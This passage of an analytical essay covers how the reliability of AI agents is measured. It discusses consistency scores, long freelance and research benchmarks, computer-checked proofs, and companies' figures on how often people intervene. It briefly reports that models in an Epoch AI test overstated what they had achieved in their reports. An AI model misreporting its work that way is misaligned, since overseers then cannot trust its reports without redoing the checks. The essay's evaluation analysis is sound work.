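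The failure rate can change during a task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments that gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. In models that answered immediately, earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Qwen3 was still about as accurate at the hundredth turn when it could reason before each answer. Engineers may therefore be able to prevent errors from multiplying, at least when the steps are simple.

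To measure consistency directly, researchers run the same task several times and count how often the agent succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced a score for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k tries at a task. The agent deals with a simulated customer, looks things up in a shop's or airline's database, and has to follow the company's rules on matters such as refunds. A program then checks whether the database ended up as it should. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single try but only about a quarter in all of eight tries.

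Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks five times, and all three succeed in 80% of their attempts. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 60 tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. Agent C always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20.

| Agent | Average success | Succeeds at least once in five tries | Succeeds in all five tries |
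|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Almost 100% | 33% |
| B | 80% | 99% | 61% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Which agent is best depends on whether the results are easy to check. If a program can check the answers, the user can run Agent A five times, discard the failures and almost always get a correct answer. Without such a check, the user is better off with Agent C, once they know which 20 tasks not to give it.

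Agents newer than GPT-4o have higher average scores, but Rabanser and colleagues found that even the newest were only modestly consistent. An agent that handles a company's refunds unsupervised has to get each customer's request right on the first try.

### Tests of whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that people have been paid to do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, product animations, data analysis and small games. Half of them had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects (six of 240), and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%.

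At about the same time, GPT-5 had an AGI score of 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Its METR curve predicts that it would succeed on about 21% of 11-hour tasks, roughly twelve times its score on the index. These results could mean that agents have the separate skills but can't combine them to finish a project.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models, while METR's tasks are mostly code. METR's study of other domains found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. If we shorten GPT-5's horizon by that much, the same curve predicts a success rate of about 1% on an 11-hour project, close to the real result. The index may therefore mainly reflect weakness in one skill, visual work. The agents tested are also more than a year old, which is a long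 time when horizons double every few months.

Epoch AI's more recent tests are harder to explain in this way, because they involve work closer to what developers train agents for. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can apparently be very good at learning an unfamiliar game and still produce work that a colleague would have to redo.

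In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether agents could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The two models in the main test hadn't seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

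The models' reports also overstated what they had achieved, so a human supervisor would have had to examine the experiments to find out how well the projects had gone.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This is a clear example of agents completing individual steps competently without producing acceptable research. However, the test covered only two projects, and an agent whose work was acceptable 70% of the time would fail both about one time in eleven.

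In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the update found that the length of the software tasks they could finish was still growing exponentially.

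### Long work that a computer can check

Agents have completed some extremely long and difficult projects in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, and it isn't clear how much of the central idea came from the agents.

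That month Anthropic also published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, but converting the proof into a form a computer can check was an enormous job. Dozens of agents did it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

These projects are far longer than the freelance jobs that earlier agents failed, and a single wrong step would have made the proofs invalid. The chance of at least one error grows with every step, so without a way to catch errors the projects would almost certainly have failed. They succeeded because a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from the ones before, can reject a bad step before the next one depends on it. An agent that gets a step right only half the time has a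 99.9% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries, and the checker can identify which try worked.

The same filter works on whole problems. If an agent proves a theorem in one of every hundred independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one proof in 459 attempts, and nobody has to read the failures. Without such a filter, an agent that got one tax return in a hundred right would be useless to an accountant.

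OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October 2026 published papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The result excited mathematicians, but an agent handling refunds would quickly be shut down if it had the same success rate. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after publication.

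Published proofs also make agents look better than they are, just as Alex Roy's crossing did for Tesla. Companies announce the problems their agents solve. The 9% figure is useful because it comes from a benchmark that counts every attempt, including failures.

### Does easy checking explain the difference?

Automatic checking probably explains a large part of this. It lets users discard bad answers, and it also gives developers the quick signals they use to train agents. Ord pointed out that METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, so they came from the kind of work where this training works best.

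Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems. Developers haven't made WeirdML a focus of training, so the result fits the explanation that progress sped up where they focused their training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results to compare with, so it could have missed a change.

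METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable results, partly because of its performance on a challenge to speed up the training of a small language model. But it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because agents also fail at work that is fairly easy to check. In Epoch AI's training-method test, agents had a number to improve and could run experiments to see whether they had succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol still got only 15% of the way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Engineers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it is.

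How long a check takes and how much it costs may matter as much as whether one exists. A proof checker can test a line in seconds, but an agent testing a training method has to train a model, and a few thousand dollars doesn't buy many attempts. A proof also contains everything needed to judge it, whereas code for a large system may pass its tests and still slow down another part of the system, and a client may reject an accurate floor plan for reasons missing from the brief.

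Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement. A mathematician still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Similarly, someone had to write a test for each of METR's tasks to determine whether an agent had succeeded. An agent's user often has no such test, and would have to do much of the job to write one.

When work can be checked easily and completely, people can already stop watching agents as they work and look only at the output that passes. Neither a 50% horizon nor a high average score is enough to justify leaving agents unsupervised on other work, because there the agent has to notice its own mistakes and report them honestly, which the two models in Epoch AI's October test did not do.

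## Human intervention in deployed AI agents

A few companies' figures on how often people intervene while AI agents work are the closest equivalent to California's disengagement reports. People can approve an action before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent, answer its questions or correct the result afterwards. Interruptions are most like disengagements, because in both a person stops a system that would otherwise have continued. But an agent may go uninterrupted because it has to ask permission for every step, so the number of interruptions means little without counts of the other kinds of intervention.

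### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in February 2026, based on millions of interactions with its Claude models. Some of the interactions came from Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow whole sessions. Others came from the service that other companies use to build on its models. There it could see only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

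A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Turn length differs from miles per disengagement because a turn ends when the agent succeeds as well as when it fails, so a 45-second turn may be a small job done properly. A faster agent also has shorter turns. Anthropic has released a mode of one model that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without changing how much the agent did alone.

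Anthropic took the rise as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The rise was smooth, whereas better models should have caused a jump at each release, so there is decent evidence that something besides the models was changing, such as users' trust. Anthropic also compared the longest turns with METR's much longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic partly acknowledged, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. Users who stop the model sooner may be allowing for its failures.

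The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that newcomers changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If so, the measure fell even though the agent had not become worse.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If the remaining sessions each needed as many approvals as before, the average number of approvals per session would fall by a quarter even if the agent and its work stayed the same.

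Interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is more plausible than Claude failing nearly twice as often for experienced users, which is what the increase would mean if interruptions were read like a disengagement rate. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

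The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable would presumably have given up before then. Trust would then seem to grow with experience even if no user had come to trust the agent more.

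Many interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stopped Claude because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much in 17%. Some users already had what they needed, or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupted for each reason in the same proportions, they stopped Claude to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns. These categories don't separate a mistake that would have wasted a minute from one that would have deleted a database, so none of them is equivalent to a critical disengagement.

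Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times Claude stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to ask for a missing password or other access. Driverless cars similarly pull over to request remote assistance. Such questions make an agent safer if it asks them at the right moments, but Anthropic could not confirm that Claude did. They also make intervention counts harder to interpret, because a developer could lower the count by training the agent to guess instead of ask.

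Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's best evidence of real improvement because it covers both how often people intervened and whether Claude succeeded. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

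For a manager who wants to stop watching, the share of sessions that needed no help matters more than the average number of interventions, but we can't calculate it from the average of 3.3 alone. If interventions were scattered at random, that share would be exp(−3.3), or about 4%, up from 0.5% in August. They probably cluster in the difficult sessions, so the true share could be much higher.

The data from other companies' agents come closer to it. About 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 27% did not. The true share without human involvement could be higher, because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none. It could also be lower, because some companies may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

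People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Waymo, by contrast, first removed its drivers in the easier part of town. Anthropic explains that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may set more of the complex tasks. Less involvement makes sense for a compiler, which programmers can test, but the explanation also implies that people withdraw for reasons unrelated to the agent's reliability.

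Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. They may have spent that time supervising the agent closely or mostly doing something else while it ran, so minutes of human attention per finished task would be more informative.

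### Google's 88 percent

Companies more often publish how much of their code AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later to 75%. Human developers review this code, so the share could reach 100% with humans still reviewing all of it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, and that people remained involved although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

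These two figures are compatible. Suppose developers make ten changes of 100 lines each. In nine of them, AI writes 90 lines and a person writes ten. In the last one, AI writes everything. AI has then written 91% of the code, but people have contributed to 90% of the changes.

The 88% figure is the better guide to autonomy, though "steer or contribute" could cover anything from one sentence of direction to rewriting half the change. The figure also seems to count a corrected typo the same as a redesigned training system. A person may still have reviewed the remaining 12% of changes before they took effect, so they weren't necessarily finished without help, and they may have been the easiest ones. A single figure can't show a trend, so if Google publishes the same measure next year with the same definition, the change will be more useful than either figure alone.

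### More code and not much more software

An agent can greatly increase output while people still watch everything it does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled their pull requests (proposed code changes), and the share the firm later reverted did not rise.

This is fairly good evidence that the developers weren't submitting large amounts of code that obviously didn't work. But if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same while output doubles, the number of reverted changes doubles too. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and programmers often fix the fault with another change instead. Developers told to submit twice as many changes might also split their work into smaller pieces, which would make each one easier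 to get right.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with finished software. AI raised activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, developers were doing about 2.2 times as much coding for each release as before. Releases may have become larger, or much of the extra code may have been waiting for someone to review it, test it or decide whether to ship it. In the second case, agents needed less help with writing code but created more human work afterwards, which a count of interruptions would miss.

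### A better agent that needs more help

Users tend to give a better agent harder tasks, which can raise its intervention rate. In the following invented example, a company gives an old agent and its replacement 1,000 tasks each, and people intervene at most once per task.

| Task | Old agent: tasks | Needed help | New agent: tasks | Needed help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 800 | 40 (5%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
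| New features | 150 | 45 (30%) | 350 | 70 (20%) |
| Whole projects | 50 | 40 (80%) | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| **All tasks** | **1,000** | **125 (12.5%)** | **1,000** | **228 (22.8%)** |

The new agent is more reliable at every kind of task, but overall interventions per task rise by 82% because the company now gives it five times as many whole projects. A reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the new agent was much less reliable.

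The company can correct for this by comparing both agents on the same mix of tasks. On the old mix, the new agent would have needed help 76 times, compared with 125 for the old agent, a drop of 39%. On the new mix, the old agent would have needed help 325 times, compared with 228 for the new agent, so the new agent needs help 30% less often. The new agent is better on both mixes, though the size of the improvement differs. A company could also make its agent look better by giving it more small fixes, much as a taxi company could improve its record by driving more freeway miles.

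### Fewer interventions and more damage

People can also intervene less because they stop noticing mistakes. A person who has approved fifty harmless actions in a row may approve the next one without reading it. Developers who have twice as many pull requests to review in the same hours have half as long for each.

Users can intervene less often even as more serious mistakes get through. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and its users catch 90 of the mistakes, so ten get through. A better version makes only 50 serious mistakes, but its users trust it more and catch only half. The intervention rate falls by 72%, from 90 interventions to 25, but 25 mistakes get through instead of ten. If the company also doubles the number of tasks because the agent is cheap, 50 get through. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues warned of the same problem with test drivers.

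Requiring a person to approve every action wouldn't necessarily help, because people who approve actions without reading them don't catch mistakes. Anthropic advises regulators against such a rule and thinks they should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sensible if someone also measures how many mistakes the people monitoring agents catch.

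### What a useful report would contain

Lin and colleagues, who described the four mismatches in California's data, propose that anyone who draws conclusions from operational records should first write an "evaluation contract" stating the assumptions that link the records to the conclusion, including what the system is being compared with. To help people judge when to stop watching AI agents, a report would need at least five kinds of figures.

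| Subject | What a company would publish | Nearest figure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Interventions for each kind and difficulty of task | Anthropic's human involvement on simple and complex tasks |
| Severity | What would have happened without each intervention | Anthropic's reasons for interruptions |
| Detection | The share of the agent's mistakes that people catch | He and colleagues' share of reverted changes |
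| Unattended operation | Tasks finished with nobody watching, and mistakes found later | The 12% of Google DeepMind's changes without human steering or contribution |
| Human comparison | The same figures for employees doing the same tasks | METR's human timings on its test tasks |

Severity should be easier to measure for agents than for cars. Engineers can often copy an agent's working environment at the moment a person steps in, then let the agent continue in the copy without help. A copy can't reproduce a real customer's reply to an email, but for an agent editing a program, it can be much closer to reality than Waymo's simulated traffic.

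A company can estimate how often people catch mistakes by planting known ones and counting how many are found, or by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 mistakes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the mistakes the first one found. If that rate holds for all mistakes, there are about 30 in total, and both reviewers missed about five. The true number is probably higher, since both reviewers tend to miss the subtlest mistakes.

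A report should count unattended tasks separately, just as robotaxi companies count rider-only miles (those driven with no human driver), and include what went wrong. A company can let the work take effect without anyone watching and audit a random sample afterwards. If it audits 300 of 10,000 tasks and finds no serious mistakes, the 3/n rule puts the rate of serious mistakes below about 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 100 in the whole batch. Audits therefore have to be large where mistakes do a lot of harm, and larger still if auditors miss some of them.

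Employees are a fairer standard for agents than perfection. They also ask questions, misread instructions and break things, and many software firms have a colleague review every change they make. Google DeepMind's 88% would look quite different if a second person also steered or contributed to 80% of the changes that people write. To compare agents with employees, the company would have to give both the same tasks and check their work equally carefully, since looking for an error only in the agent's work would make the agent seem worse.

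Developers can't easily produce such a report alone. Anthropic sees the actions of other companies' agents, but it can't reliably group them into sessions or see what happened to the finished work. Its customers see the results, but may not keep detailed records of what the agent did. Jellyfish Research has tried to connect the two by matching records of people's input to Claude Code with measures of coding output from GitHub. A company that added its own records of later faults could fill in much of the table for its agents.
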